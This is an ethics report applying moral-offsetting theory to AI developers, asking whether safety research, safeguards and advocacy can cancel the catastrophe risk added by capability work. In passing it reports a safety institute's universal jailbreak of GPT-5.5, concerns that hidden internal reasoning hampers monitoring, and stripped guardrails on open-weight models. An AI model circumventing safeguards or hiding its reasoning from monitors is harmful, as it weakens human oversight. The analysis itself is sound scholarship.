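# Can AI Developers' Safety Work Offset the Catastrophic Risk They Impose?

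## What moral offsetting is

Moral offsetting is the practice of pairing a harmful or risky act with a separate, beneficial act in order to make the first one permissible. The best-known example is the air passenger who pays for tree planting to make up for a flight's emissions. Philosophers have developed most of the theory using cases like this, along with less familiar ones about arsonists, revolvers and polluted rivers. This report applies the idea to developers, the companies that build frontier AI models. They do capability work, which makes AI systems more powerful, and many also do safety work, meaning research on keeping AI under control, safeguards on their own products, and advocacy for regulation. The question is whether safety work can make up for capability work if capability work raises the chance of a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably grave and irreversible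 loss, such as permanent loss of control over AI.

A developer might train a more dangerous model than any it has built before and, around the same time, publish safety research for anyone to use. Real developers combine danger and precaution in similar ways. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, was the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity tier of the company's own classification scheme. OpenAI said that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. The company also held back parts of the release for several weeks to build and test stronger protections, limited the most advanced cyber features to vetted users, and promised wider access for defenders.

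The heads of these companies have themselves spoken of human extinction, a far greater harm than a model breaking into computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes some of their remarks. Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk of xAI called AI a fundamental risk to civilization. Farrell (2026) reported in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* that staff have also warned about models too powerful to release.

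Developers seldom use the word "offset" for their safety work. Philosophers and critics use it, and anyone who applies it to a company is interpreting what the company does.

### Risk, baseline and net risk

To impose a risk is to act in a way that raises other people's chance of harm. People do this all the time. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of driving to work, which carries a small chance that the brakes fail. An act can impose a risk even if no harm follows. Someone who fires a gun in a crowded street acts recklessly even if the bullet hits nobody, and even if an all-knowing ballistics expert could have predicted the miss. Barry and Cullity argue in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* that what matters is the probability supported by the evidence we can reasonably require the agent to know. A developer therefore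 cannot answer a complaint about risk by pointing out, years later, that no catastrophe happened.

Barry and Cullity measure the risk in an act by its effect on people's *prospects*, meaning the outcomes that might follow and how harmful and how probable each one is. Their example is a lottery that will harm one person. Everyone's number is on a ball in a bag, and somebody shakes the bag just before the draw. The shake will probably change who is harmed, but it doesn't change anyone's chance of being harmed, so it imposes no risk on anyone.

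A person can also raise a risk and then lower it again, as in an example from Byrne's *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die*. A gunslinger is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using a revolver with four bullets in eight chambers, so Ben's chance of death is four in eight. Annie swaps the gun for one with six chambers, which raises the chance to four in six. She then removes one bullet, which lowers it to three in six. The net risk of her two acts is the difference between the risk Ben faces after both and the risk he would have faced if she had done neither, which here is zero. If she had removed two bullets, his chance of death would have been two in six, lower than if she had done nothing.

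"If she had done neither" names the baseline, the imagined situation against which an agent's effect is measured. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* reports the simplest version, which Barry and Cullity call the Standard Baseline. It is the prospect of harm that a population would face without the set of actions being judged. In their running example, a man drives a motor boat on a river and releases 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream. On the same trip he runs an extractor that removes 100 units. Compared with a day on which he neither boats nor extracts, the town faces no extra risk.

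The choice of baseline can change whether a developer appears to reduce or increase risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10 per cent if a developer did nothing, 12 per cent if it did only its capability work, and 11 per cent if it did both capability and safety work. The safety work lowers the risk by one percentage point compared with capability work alone, but the developer as a whole still raises it by one point compared with doing nothing. Only the second comparison measures net risk, so a company that advertises the first has not shown whether it has offset the risk it added.

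### The four kinds of offset

John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, define an offset as a separate action that does at least as much good as the harmful action did harm, and that the agent performs intending to make the harmful action permissible. They divide offsets into four kinds, according to how the second action deals with the harm from the first. In their example, Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot.

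Hiroki might catch the brick before it lands. John and colleagues call this *harm prevention*: the second act stops the first from hurting anyone.

In *compensatory* offsetting, the benefit goes to the person who was harmed. If the brick breaks one of Gemma's bones, Hiroki might pay her hospital bills, help her around the house and give her some extra money, though he has still hurt and wronged her. Askell (2016), in *Can we offset immorality?*, gives the everyday example of a friend who breaks a promise to come to your game and takes you out to dinner to make up for it.

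Hiroki might instead leave Gemma with her broken foot and donate to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, sparing other people an injury like hers. John and colleagues call this *non-compensatory, on-target* offsetting, "on-target" because the harm averted resembles the harm done. Or he might give the money to UNICEF, which will help children in ways that have nothing to do with feet. This is *non-compensatory, off-target* offsetting, and John and colleagues know of nothing popularly described as offsetting that fits this category. People who offset seem to feel that the good deed should at least address the same kind of harm as the bad one.

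The kind of offsetting matters because moral theories treat each kind differently. Most theories can allow that Hiroki deserves little blame if he catches the brick, but far fewer allow that a gift to bricklayers makes it permissible to break Gemma's foot.

Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* defines the concept more narrowly, with three conditions. The harmful act must still be harmful even if the agent also does the good act. It must be possible to do the good act without the harmful one. And the agent must do the good act in order to offset the harmful one.

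Each condition excludes cases that would otherwise count as offsetting. A parent who drops a child at soccer practice does wrong only if they never return, but nobody would say that the pick-up "offsets" the drop-off. The pick-up leaves no harm, so the first condition fails. The second condition excludes a rescuer who steps on a bystander's foot because there is no other way to reach five people in danger. That necessity is why the rescue justifies the step, whereas a typical offsetter, such as an air passenger who plants trees, could plant them without flying. Foerster finds the third condition, about motive, the least obviously necessary, and John and colleagues note that offsetting could be defined without it. Leaving it out is convenient when assessing companies, whose motives are mixed and hard to read. One can then ask whether safety work *would* make capability work permissible without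 first settling why the company does it.

Foerster also distinguishes two ways a good act might offset a bad one. It might cancel the wrongness of the bad act, so that an agent who does both has done nothing impermissible, or it might cancel only the blame, so that the agent has still done wrong but is, on the whole, no worse a person than before. Foerster allows for partial offsets too, where the good act makes the bad one less wrong without making it permissible. The question about developers is mainly about wrongness, because people who live under a risk of catastrophe have a much greater interest in whether anyone may impose it on them than in the moral character of the company's staff.

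### Why a safer product is not yet an offset

John and colleagues count harm prevention as a kind of offset, while Foerster's first condition excludes it. They differ mostly over how to use the word "offset," but Foerster's usage is more helpful in the case of AI developers, as an example in a later blog post shows.

In Vacchablogga's *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019), Foerster describes a car whose brakes work so poorly that it is likely to hurt someone. Driving it in that state is wrong, but driving it is permissible if the owner repairs the brakes first. The repair stops the driving from being dangerous, rather than producing a separate benefit that outweighs an injury. John and colleagues give a similar example of a factory owner who fits a filter to the smokestack so that the carbon never gets out.

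Safeguards on a developer's own model reduce the risk that the model imposes rather than offsetting it, much as repairing a car's brakes makes the car less dangerous to others. Examples include training the model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, restricting its strongest features to vetted users, and delaying a release to test protections. These safeguards don't work perfectly, so any offset would have to cover the risk that remains.

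A developer therefore may not count its safeguards twice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model without safeguards would add 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and that safeguards remove 1.5 of them. The developer still imposes 0.5 points of risk. It cannot subtract the 1.5 points again and claim to have reduced risk by 1 point overall, because the safeguards only removed danger that its own model would have created. Compared with a world without the model, safeguards on that model can at best reduce the added risk to zero.

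Outsiders often find it hard to tell how much risk remains. OpenAI released a version of its GPT-5.5 model to the general public and relied on refusals and a vetting programme to prevent misuse of its cyber capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, needed six hours of expert effort to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the safeguards. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, but the institute was unable to test the final configuration properly.

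Capability work can also make a model's safety harder to check. Reports suggested that Astra uses recurrent depth, which moves part of the model's reasoning out of readable text and into internal computations. Rediff reported that the technique lowers costs and improves performance, but that several safety researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, objected that it could make it harder to monitor what the model is doing.

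This doesn't require a developer to eliminate all risk from its products before releasing them. Even drivers with well-maintained brakes impose some risk on others, and hardly anyone thinks driving is wrong for that reason. But that risk is excusable because it is small and driving is useful. A developer would have to show that its remaining risk of causing a catastrophe is also small and that its products are useful.

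### Sorting the rest of a developer's safety work

Much safety work reaches beyond the developer's own models. To sort it, one has to ask whose danger each piece of work reduces.

A single piece of published safety research can both reduce a developer's own risk and offset it. If a developer publishes a better method for detecting deception in a model and applies it to its own systems, it reduces the risk it imposes, as in the brake repair example. If a rival applies the method, people escape a similar harm from a different source, so the research is also an on-target offset, like the gift to the bricklayers. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes Anthropic as a major driver of the industry's safety practices through its training methods, scaling policy and long reports before each launch. To the extent that other companies became more careful as a result, Anthropic can count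 this as an offset, which it could not do with its own safeguards.

Defences against systems already released are closer to the extractor in the river, since they address a danger that exists whatever the developer does next. Barry and Cullity call this type of offset "sequestering". The danger from a released system may be permanent. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model, it published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone could run a copy. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign of safety testing before the release and pointed out that users can easily remove the guardrails from such a model and that nobody can recall it once it is released. According to the newsletter, v3.2 itself was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. A successor might be, and the only remedy then would be better defences.

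Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a mixed case. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic gave it to a group of organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work. Withholding the model avoids a risk rather than offsetting one. Repairing a flaw that some other system could already exploit is a separate benefit, and could count as an offset. But if only Mythos was good enough to find the flaw, the repair mostly protects the public from Mythos and later models like it, some of which will be Anthropic's own.

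Policy advocacy can also combine prevention with offsetting. A law that binds every developer makes the advocate's own products safer, which is prevention, but it also offsets harm by restraining competitors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a reason to value that restraint highly. It argues that companies that fear catastrophe but race anyway face a collective action problem, and that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. However, advocacy may achieve nothing. If offsets are judged by their expected effect, a one-in-ten chance of a good law counts for about a tenth as much as the law itself.

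The remaining possible offset is displacing less careful rivals. A developer may believe that somebody will build dangerous AI regardless, and that it is better for a cautious company to hold the lead. Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him. Barry and Cullity call preventing someone else from adding a danger "forestalling", but displacement by competition is an odd example of it. A company could pay a rival to stop without building anything, whereas one that outcompetes a rival does so *by means of* the dangerous model. Foerster's second condition then fails, and the company resembles the rescuer who steps on the foot more than the passenger who plants trees. Its defence is that it chose the lesser evil, which depends on whether the rival would have done worse and whether it actually did less. The same applies to any safety research that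 a developer could do only by studying its own frontier model.

Two of the four kinds matter little here. Compensation is close to useless against extinction, since nobody would be left to receive it, and any payment would have to come beforehand. Off-target benefits, such as a model that speeds up medical research, may be very large, but they are not safety work. A developer that appeals to them is arguing that the risk is worth taking, not that it has made up for the risk.

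### Three views

Philosophers who have thought about offsetting disagree about what it can achieve, and their positions carry over to developers as three views.

On the view that *only net risk matters*, a developer whose capability and safety work together leave people no more likely to suffer a catastrophe is in the same moral position as one that did neither. John Broome similarly holds that a traveller who offsets all their emissions does no harm by them. Baras's *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) sets out Broome's thesis in order to reject it.

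Barry and Cullity (2021) defend the view that *only some risk reductions count*. On this view, pairing a risky act with a protective one sometimes makes the pair permissible, depending on how the agent brings the risk back down.

On the view that *grave harms are beyond offsetting*, no amount of safety work can make it permissible for a developer to risk everyone's lives. This view likens the developer to the man in John and colleagues' example who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety in other people's homes.

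## The view that only net risk matters

The case for judging developers by net risk starts from the fact that the warming effect of carbon dioxide depends on the total in the atmosphere, whoever emitted it. Broome reasons that a traveller who adds a unit of gas and also causes a unit to leave the atmosphere adds nothing on balance. Baras's *Carbon Offsetting* quotes Broome as writing that "the climate does not care which particular molecules are warming it". On this view, a traveller who offsets all their emissions does no harm by emitting, and so does nobody an injustice.

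Baras rejects this argument, but first he sets it out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. *Empirical premise.* When you emit and offset, the net result is the same as if you had not emitted.
2. *Moral premise.* Other things being equal, the net result is what matters morally about emissions.
3. *Conclusion.* Other things being equal, emitting and offsetting is morally equivalent to not emitting.

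"Other things being equal" sets aside the flight's other effects, such as local air pollution and whatever good the trip does. The moral premise covers only emissions, so a person can accept it without being a consequentialist, who thinks that only the consequences of acts matter. Broome's claim is slightly weaker than the conclusion. He argues that the offsetter commits no injustice, and Baras strengthens this into full equivalence to make the issue easier to see.

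Applied to a developer, both premises concern the chance of catastrophe instead of the harm from climate change.

### Why the total might be what matters

On Broome's account, balanced emissions leave no victim. Offsetting therefore differs from stealing something and then preventing a theft somewhere else, a comparison some climate activists use to mock it, because the first theft still leaves a victim. Foerster likewise argues on Vacchablogga that carbon emissions do harm only by contributing to climate change, and that a carbon-neutral person has not contributed to it.

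This reasoning applies fairly well to catastrophes. People who might die in one care how likely it is, but have little reason to care which company's model causes it. If the chance is 10 per cent with or without the developer, the developer has not made them any less safe.

If carbon offsets work perfectly, nobody suffers from the traveller's emissions. But a developer can balance its risks perfectly and still cause a catastrophe, because its own model might be the one that goes wrong. It would then have killed people without having raised their chance of dying. A defender of the net-risk view can reply that we should judge an act by the risks it carried when the agent chose it, as with the gun fired in a crowded street.

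Baras considers another defence of the moral premise, which he suspects lies behind many people's intuitions. Most people who reject consequentialism think it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but would accept killing one to save five million, because they think consequences override other moral concerns when the stakes are high enough. One traveller's emissions do far less damage than that, so a defender of carbon offsets has to argue that each person should judge their own emissions in light of the enormous harm from everyone's.

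A developer's effect on risk might be large enough to make that step unnecessary. About eight billion people are alive, so a tenth of a percentage point of extinction risk comes to eight million expected deaths. If a developer lowered the risk by that much, critics would need a very strong reason to say it should have stayed out of the industry.

### Whether the net result is really the same

Baras thinks the most important objections to real carbon offsets are factual. Mintz-Woo likewise suggests that perhaps most objections in climate ethics are factual rather than moral. Most of the factual problems that Baras lists have close counterparts in AI.

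An offset may not last as long as the harm it is meant to cancel. Burning fossil fuel releases carbon that would otherwise have stayed out of the atmosphere for 100 to 200 million years on average, whereas a tree returns most of its carbon within about a hundred years. Similarly, a safeguard that works on this year's models may fail on next year's, while the knowledge of how to build dangerous models remains. Offsets also tend to arrive late. Baras reports that Lufthansa sold immediate reductions at €770 per tonne and reductions ten years later at €20. A developer that releases a model now and relies on research that won't be ready for three years leaves people exposed until then, and later research cannot undo an extinction.

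Other problems arise when the agent leaves some effects out of the calculation. A passenger who offsets a share of the aircraft's fuel has not counted the aircraft's construction or the example they set for other travellers. Baras, who teaches ethics, says that the example he sets especially worries him. A developer likewise has to count how its models affect how fast its rivals move.

The reductions may also be smaller than they appear. A donation lacks additionality if it funds a wind farm that somebody else would have built anyway. A donation might also protect one forest but drive the loggers to another, which Baras calls leakage. An AI developer could cause leakage if it persuaded one rival to hold back and that rival's engineers then moved to a third company.

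The best reply to these objections is to buy extra offsets. If only half of the promised reduction will happen, a traveller can buy twice as much. Baras accepts that this could work in principle, although estimating the right amount is hard. A developer could likewise aim to remove much more risk than it adds. But a developer can't buy risk reduction in set amounts, as a traveller can buy offsets by the tonne, so doubling its safety budget might not double the reduction.

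Lukas Tank argues in *Offsetting and Past Emissions* that justice requires net zero over a whole lifetime, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that our past emissions are still doing harm. For almost everyone, this means removing more than they emit for a while. By the same reasoning, if a developer's earlier models or published methods are still making AI more dangerous, balancing this year's risks is not enough.

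Someone who thinks that only net risk matters can accept all of these objections as corrections to how net risk is calculated, without giving up that moral premise.

### Whether it matters how the agent gets there

Baras's main objection to the moral premise is about personal involvement. Suppose many people are secretly adding toxin to a source of drinking water, and others will suffer terribly as a result. You can add some toxin and then extract the same amount, or you can leave the water alone. Baras thinks leaving it alone is significantly better, because adding toxin involves you in a harmful scheme. He connects this to the common beliefs that killing is worse than letting die and that complicity is wrong even when it makes no difference to the outcome.

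Two colleagues, Ron Aboodi and David Enoch, objected that someone could buy enough offsets that emitting and offsetting would leave less greenhouse gas in the atmosphere than not emitting. Doing neither would then keep that person from causing harm, but it would be worse for the people whom climate change will hurt. Baras agrees that emitting and offsetting is better when the reduction is significant, but says he has no clear intuitions when it is small.

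Baras illustrates the point with a private jet. If a rich man doesn't buy the jet, someone else will, and will emit slightly less than he would have. Baras thinks buying it would be wrong because of the man's personal involvement. But the example can't show that involvement matters, because buying the jet also raises emissions, which makes it wrong on the net-result view too. A better test would have the other buyer emit slightly *more*. Many developers believe they face a rival like that.

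In that version of the case, the size of the reduction matters a great deal, and Baras's concession helps developers more than it helps travellers. A slight cut in one person's emissions makes almost no difference to anyone, but a slight cut in extinction risk could be worth millions of expected lives, which is significant. Personal involvement still gives a developer a reason to stay out if the developer's net effect on risk is zero, but that reason weakens quickly as the net reduction in risk grows.

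Baras also doubts that people can fully offset their emissions by paying others to do what those others already ought to do. Barry and Cullity develop this objection in more detail.

### What developers claim

A developer might defend itself by claiming that its safety work cancels the risk it adds, that its products do more good than harm, or that it is better than whoever would replace it. Only the first is a claim of offsetting, and developers rarely make it.

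Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) opens by explaining that the company was founded because its founders believed AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and weren't confident that it would go well. These beliefs are a reason to prepare, but they don't show that another developer makes the world safer. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, complained that the statement never discussed how the company's actions would affect other developers, or why they would pay attention to its safety research. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* worried that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up progress by racing each other.

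Later in 2023, Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment limited the risk from Anthropic's own models, whatever anyone else did, and Anthropic could not exceed that limit by reducing risk elsewhere.

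Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It also wrote that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", which is very close to Broome's moral premise.

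In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for it: tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections planned for later models alone. It also claimed some influence on other companies, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy.

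The new policy's stated aim is that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", but it does not claim that safety work cancels the risk from Anthropic's models. The policy also allows for "marginal risk analysis", an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose. Anthropic must still report the absolute risk, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any decision that relies heavily on the marginal argument.

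The policy doesn't rule out pausing. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a significant lead but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not matched their protections. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it also remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

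In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as a "middle way" between not building AI, which would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it recklessly fast. This combines the claim that the company does more good than harm with the claim that it is better than the alternative. But Amodei also wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers had to slow their capability work so that prevention could keep up.

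Amodei came closest to claiming an offset in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic was founded on the theory that a company that built carefully, published its safety methods and advocated for sensible rules could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. This is a claim about net risk, and it uses the right baseline. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy. As evidence, he says the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and that rivals take more interest in a safety practice when job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic.

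This evidence concerns the risk that Anthropic removes. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he doesn't estimate by how much, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the net effect is positive or negative. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

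OpenAI's leaders have mostly talked about limiting the danger that developers add. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*, reported that Altman said in September that the company would slow down without waiting for legislation, and that pacing is not stopping. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea but that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. These are proposals to add less risk in future,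 and in making them OpenAI's leaders did not claim that the company has cancelled the risk it has already added.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal, as the blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Someone could support it whether they thought Google DeepMind had raised or lowered the risk.

### Working out the net change

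The test that the net-risk view sets for developers can be written as a formula:

**net change in risk = risk added by capability work − risk removed by safety work**

A developer passes if the result is zero or less. The figures below are invented, and are in percentage points of catastrophe risk.

| Item | Change in risk |
|---|---|
| Capability work, after the developer's own safeguards | +2.0 |
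| Safety work that the developer was already paid to do | −0.6 |
| Defences against systems already released | −0.5 |
| Preventing a rival's riskier model | −1.0 |
| **Net change** | **−0.1** |

The developer adds 2.0 points of risk and removes 2.1, so it passes. On this view, it doesn't matter that somebody was already paying for part of the safety work, as long as the work would not have happened without the developer. Other views use a different baseline and would not count every row.

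The result depends heavily on how much risk from the rival the developer prevented. If it had prevented none, it would raise the risk by 0.9 points. If it had prevented 0.8 points instead of 1.0, it would still raise the risk by 0.1 points. This figure is probably the hardest to check, because it concerns a model that nobody built.

The first row also depends on what rivals would have done. Baras mentions that an airline passenger may add less to emissions than a carbon calculator estimates, because the plane will often fly whether or not that passenger boards. A developer can similarly argue that its model adds little risk because a rival would soon have released one just as dangerous. But if it lowers the first row for that reason, it can't also take credit in the fourth row for preventing the rival's model.

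Uncertainty raises a further problem. Baras cites the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues that it is unfair to gamble with other people's lives as if they were all comfortable with risk. She thinks we should give extra weight to the worse outcomes when we don't know how cautious those people are. On this view, an expected net effect of zero would not be enough for a carbon emitter, because the true effect might be more warming.

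This objection has less force against a developer, at least if a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Suppose the 1.0 in the fourth row is the average of two equally likely cases, one in which the rival would have added 2.0 points of risk and one in which it would have added none. The developer's net effect is then either −1.1 or +0.9. For the people at risk, this amounts to a chance of catastrophe that is 0.1 points lower, which even a very cautious person would prefer. Such a person might still doubt that the two cases were equally likely, and ask for a larger margin for that reason.

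### Why a consequentialist would ask for more

Broome's argument requires agents only to reduce the harm they do to zero, because an agent who does no harm does no injustice. Consequentialists have no reason to stop at zero, because they look for the option with the best results among everything the agent could have done.

Consequentialism gives people no special reason to offset the harm they cause. Broome argues that $30 does more good if it pays for tuberculosis treatment than if it offsets a flight. He recommends the offset anyway, because he thinks we have a stronger duty to prevent harm that we cause than to prevent other harm. Baras points out that a consequentialist can't give this answer. For a consequentialist, we should buy offsets instead of medicine only if they do more good, and in that case we should buy them whether or not we have flown. A consequentialist developer would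 likewise reduce whichever risks it could reduce most, whether or not it had created them.

The obvious alternative for the developer in the table is to do the safety work and skip the capability work. If all of the safety work could go ahead without the capability work, the net change in risk would be −2.1 points instead of −0.1. In that case, the developer passes Broome's test but leaves the risk 2.0 points higher than necessary.

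The best defence of this view is that the safety work depends on the capability work. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside Anthropic, claims that the company's ability to do safety work depends in large part on its access to frontier technology. If the company ran short of computing power or missed an important technical advance, its safety work would suffer too.

The table shows how strong this dependence would have to be. If only the fourth row depended on capability work, because the developer could displace its rival only by competing with it, then giving up capability work would still lower the risk by 1.1 points. That is much better than 0.1. For capability work to be worth doing on grounds of risk alone, it has to make possible more safety than it destroys. Here, that means more than 2.0 of the 2.1 points removed would have to disappear without it. (A consequentialist would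 also weigh AI's other benefits.)

The developer could also choose an option in between, such as staying some way behind the frontier. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this added 0.5 points and removed 1.2. The net change would be −0.7, which is better than its current −0.1. Amodei concedes that Anthropic would still have some influence on other companies if it were not in the lead, though less.

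Amodei's September essay contains evidence on both sides of the dependence claim. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to show much deception or to act coherently in the world. This suggests that some safety research needs capable models. But he describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two of research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, much of the research can continue without a more powerful model. Researchers can also study a frontier model without building one themselves, and Amodei wants outside evaluators to have access to companies' models and training processes similar to that of employees.

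Anthropic's delay suggests that capability work can hinder safety work. In November 2026, it postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, but dozens of engineers moved from capability work to teams working on safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow.

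## The view that only some risk reductions count

The developer in the table lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points, but only if it can take credit for work it was already paid to do and for a model that a rival never built. Barry and Cullity (2021) think such credits often fail to justify the risk an agent adds. They developed their criterion, the Principle of Aggregate Risk-Imposition, from a series of cases in which someone pairs a risky act with a protective one and still seems to do wrong.

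### Three boat trips

The cases take place on the river described earlier, where each motorboat trip releases 100 units of toxin and so adds one expected cancer death downstream.

In *Boating and Extracting*, the man also removes 100 units, and Barry and Cullity judge that he may do this. They compare him with a rower who releases no toxin. Rowing stirs the water, so, like shaking the lottery bag, it may change who falls ill without adding to anyone's risk. They think the same is true of boating with an extractor.

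In *Business Opportunity*, the townspeople pool their money and hire the man to take 100 units out of the river. He does, then goes boating and puts 100 units back, so the town has paid him and is no safer. Berkey, who disputes other parts of the theory, agrees that the extraction can't help justify the boat trip, because the man already owed the town that extraction.

In *Boating and Buying Off*, a neighbour called Ned plans to go boating without an extractor. The man pays Ned to cancel and then goes boating himself. The river ends up with as much toxin as if he had done neither, and we can assume that he had no duty to pay Ned. Barry and Cullity still think he acts wrongly, because he has only replaced Ned's wrong with his own.

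The extractor sequesters toxin that is already in the river, whereas paying Ned forestalls toxin that he would have added. Similarly, planting trees sequesters carbon, while giving people cleaner cooking stoves forestalls emissions.

### Four baselines

Barry and Cullity explain these verdicts by comparing what the agent does with several baselines. Berkey quotes their definitions of the first three.

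All three boaters pass on the *Standard Baseline*, the simple comparison with a day on which the agent does none of these things.

The *Moralized Baseline* applies when some of the agent's acts fulfil an independent obligation to reduce people's risk. It is the prospect those people would face if the agent did only what he owed. In *Business Opportunity*, the baseline is a river with 100 units less toxin and no boat trip, so the trip adds one expected death compared with it.

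The *Attributional Baseline* applies when the agent's acts might prevent someone else from imposing a risk. It is the prospect people would face if the other person did not impose the risk and the agent did not act. In *Boating and Buying Off*, the baseline is a day on which neither man goes boating. Compared with that day, the trip again adds one expected death.

The *Combined Baseline* merges the other baselines for cases that have several of these features. If a case involves both an unpaid debt and Ned, the baseline is that the agent does what he owes, Ned stays at home, and nothing else happens.

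A set of acts passes only if it imposes no excessive risk on any person or group relative to any of these baselines. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10 per cent if the developer in the table did nothing, and one percentage point of that risk would come from the rival's model. With its capability and safety work, the chance is 9.9 per cent.

| Baseline | What happens in it | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's effect |
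|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The developer does nothing, and the rival builds its model | 10.0% | −0.1 |
| Moralized | The developer does only the safety work it owes, and the rival builds its model | 9.4% | +0.5 |
| Attributional | The developer does nothing, and the rival does not build its model | 9.0% | +0.9 |
| Combined | The developer does only the safety work it owes, and the rival does not build its model | 8.4% | +1.5 |

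The developer passes under the Standard Baseline and adds risk under the other three. Under the Combined Baseline, the only safety work that still counts in its favour is defences against systems already released, which contribute 0.5 points.

The theory forbids only *excessive* risk, so a positive net risk can still be permissible. Barry and Cullity rely on this when they admit that carbon offsets usually take effect after the emissions. Broome estimates that one person's lifetime emissions will shorten other people's lives by about six months in total, assuming the gas stays in the atmosphere for more than 1,000 years. Barry and Cullity calculate that if the offsets lag by an average of a year, about a thousandth of that harm remains, or four hours of life. They consider this small enough for convenience or enjoyment to justify. For comparison, they estimate that 50 years of driving in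 the United States takes about 80 hours of life from young pedestrians alone.

A developer can't expect its remaining risk to be so small. Half a percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 40 million expected deaths. Delay also leaves a larger share of the risk in place if the dangerous period is short. If the risk from a model is spread evenly over ten years and the matching protection arrives a year late, a tenth of the risk remains instead of a thousandth.

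The developer also can't leave that risk in place and spend the money on another good cause. Barry and Cullity argue that someone who could do an activity safely can't justify doing it dangerously by giving other people the money the precautions would have cost. A developer that skimped on protection to fund cancer research would be doing the same thing.

### "Someone less careful will build it"

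Developers who say that somebody worse would build dangerous AI if they didn't are claiming credit for forestalling. On Barry and Cullity's theory, they get no credit for this, because the Attributional Baseline leaves out the rival's model.

Not everyone agrees that the man who pays Ned does wrong. *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?* (Chappell 2020) defends a polluter in almost the same position, using a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A woman with a barrel of toxic waste sees her neighbour about to pour his own barrel into the river. She pays him to dispose of his cleanly, then pours hers in, and the waste ruins a farm downstream. Chappell blames the neighbour, who would have ruined the farm himself if she had not been there. She would have disposed of hers cleanly if she had been the only one with a barrel. Two barrels needed safe disposal, and she paid for one while he paid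 for neither.

Hare replied in the comments that the woman could have paid her neighbour and then gone home, in which case the farm would have been fine. He compared her to someone who pulls you out of the path of a great white shark, accepts $10 to throw you back, and watches the shark eat you as it would have done anyway. Chappell agrees with Hare about the shark case. He thinks we sometimes have a duty to improve a situation, not only to avoid making it worse, and that the case for this duty is stronger when the stakes are higher. If the pollution would kill people, he says, the woman "might well be obliged" both to pay off her neighbour and to keep her own waste out of the river.

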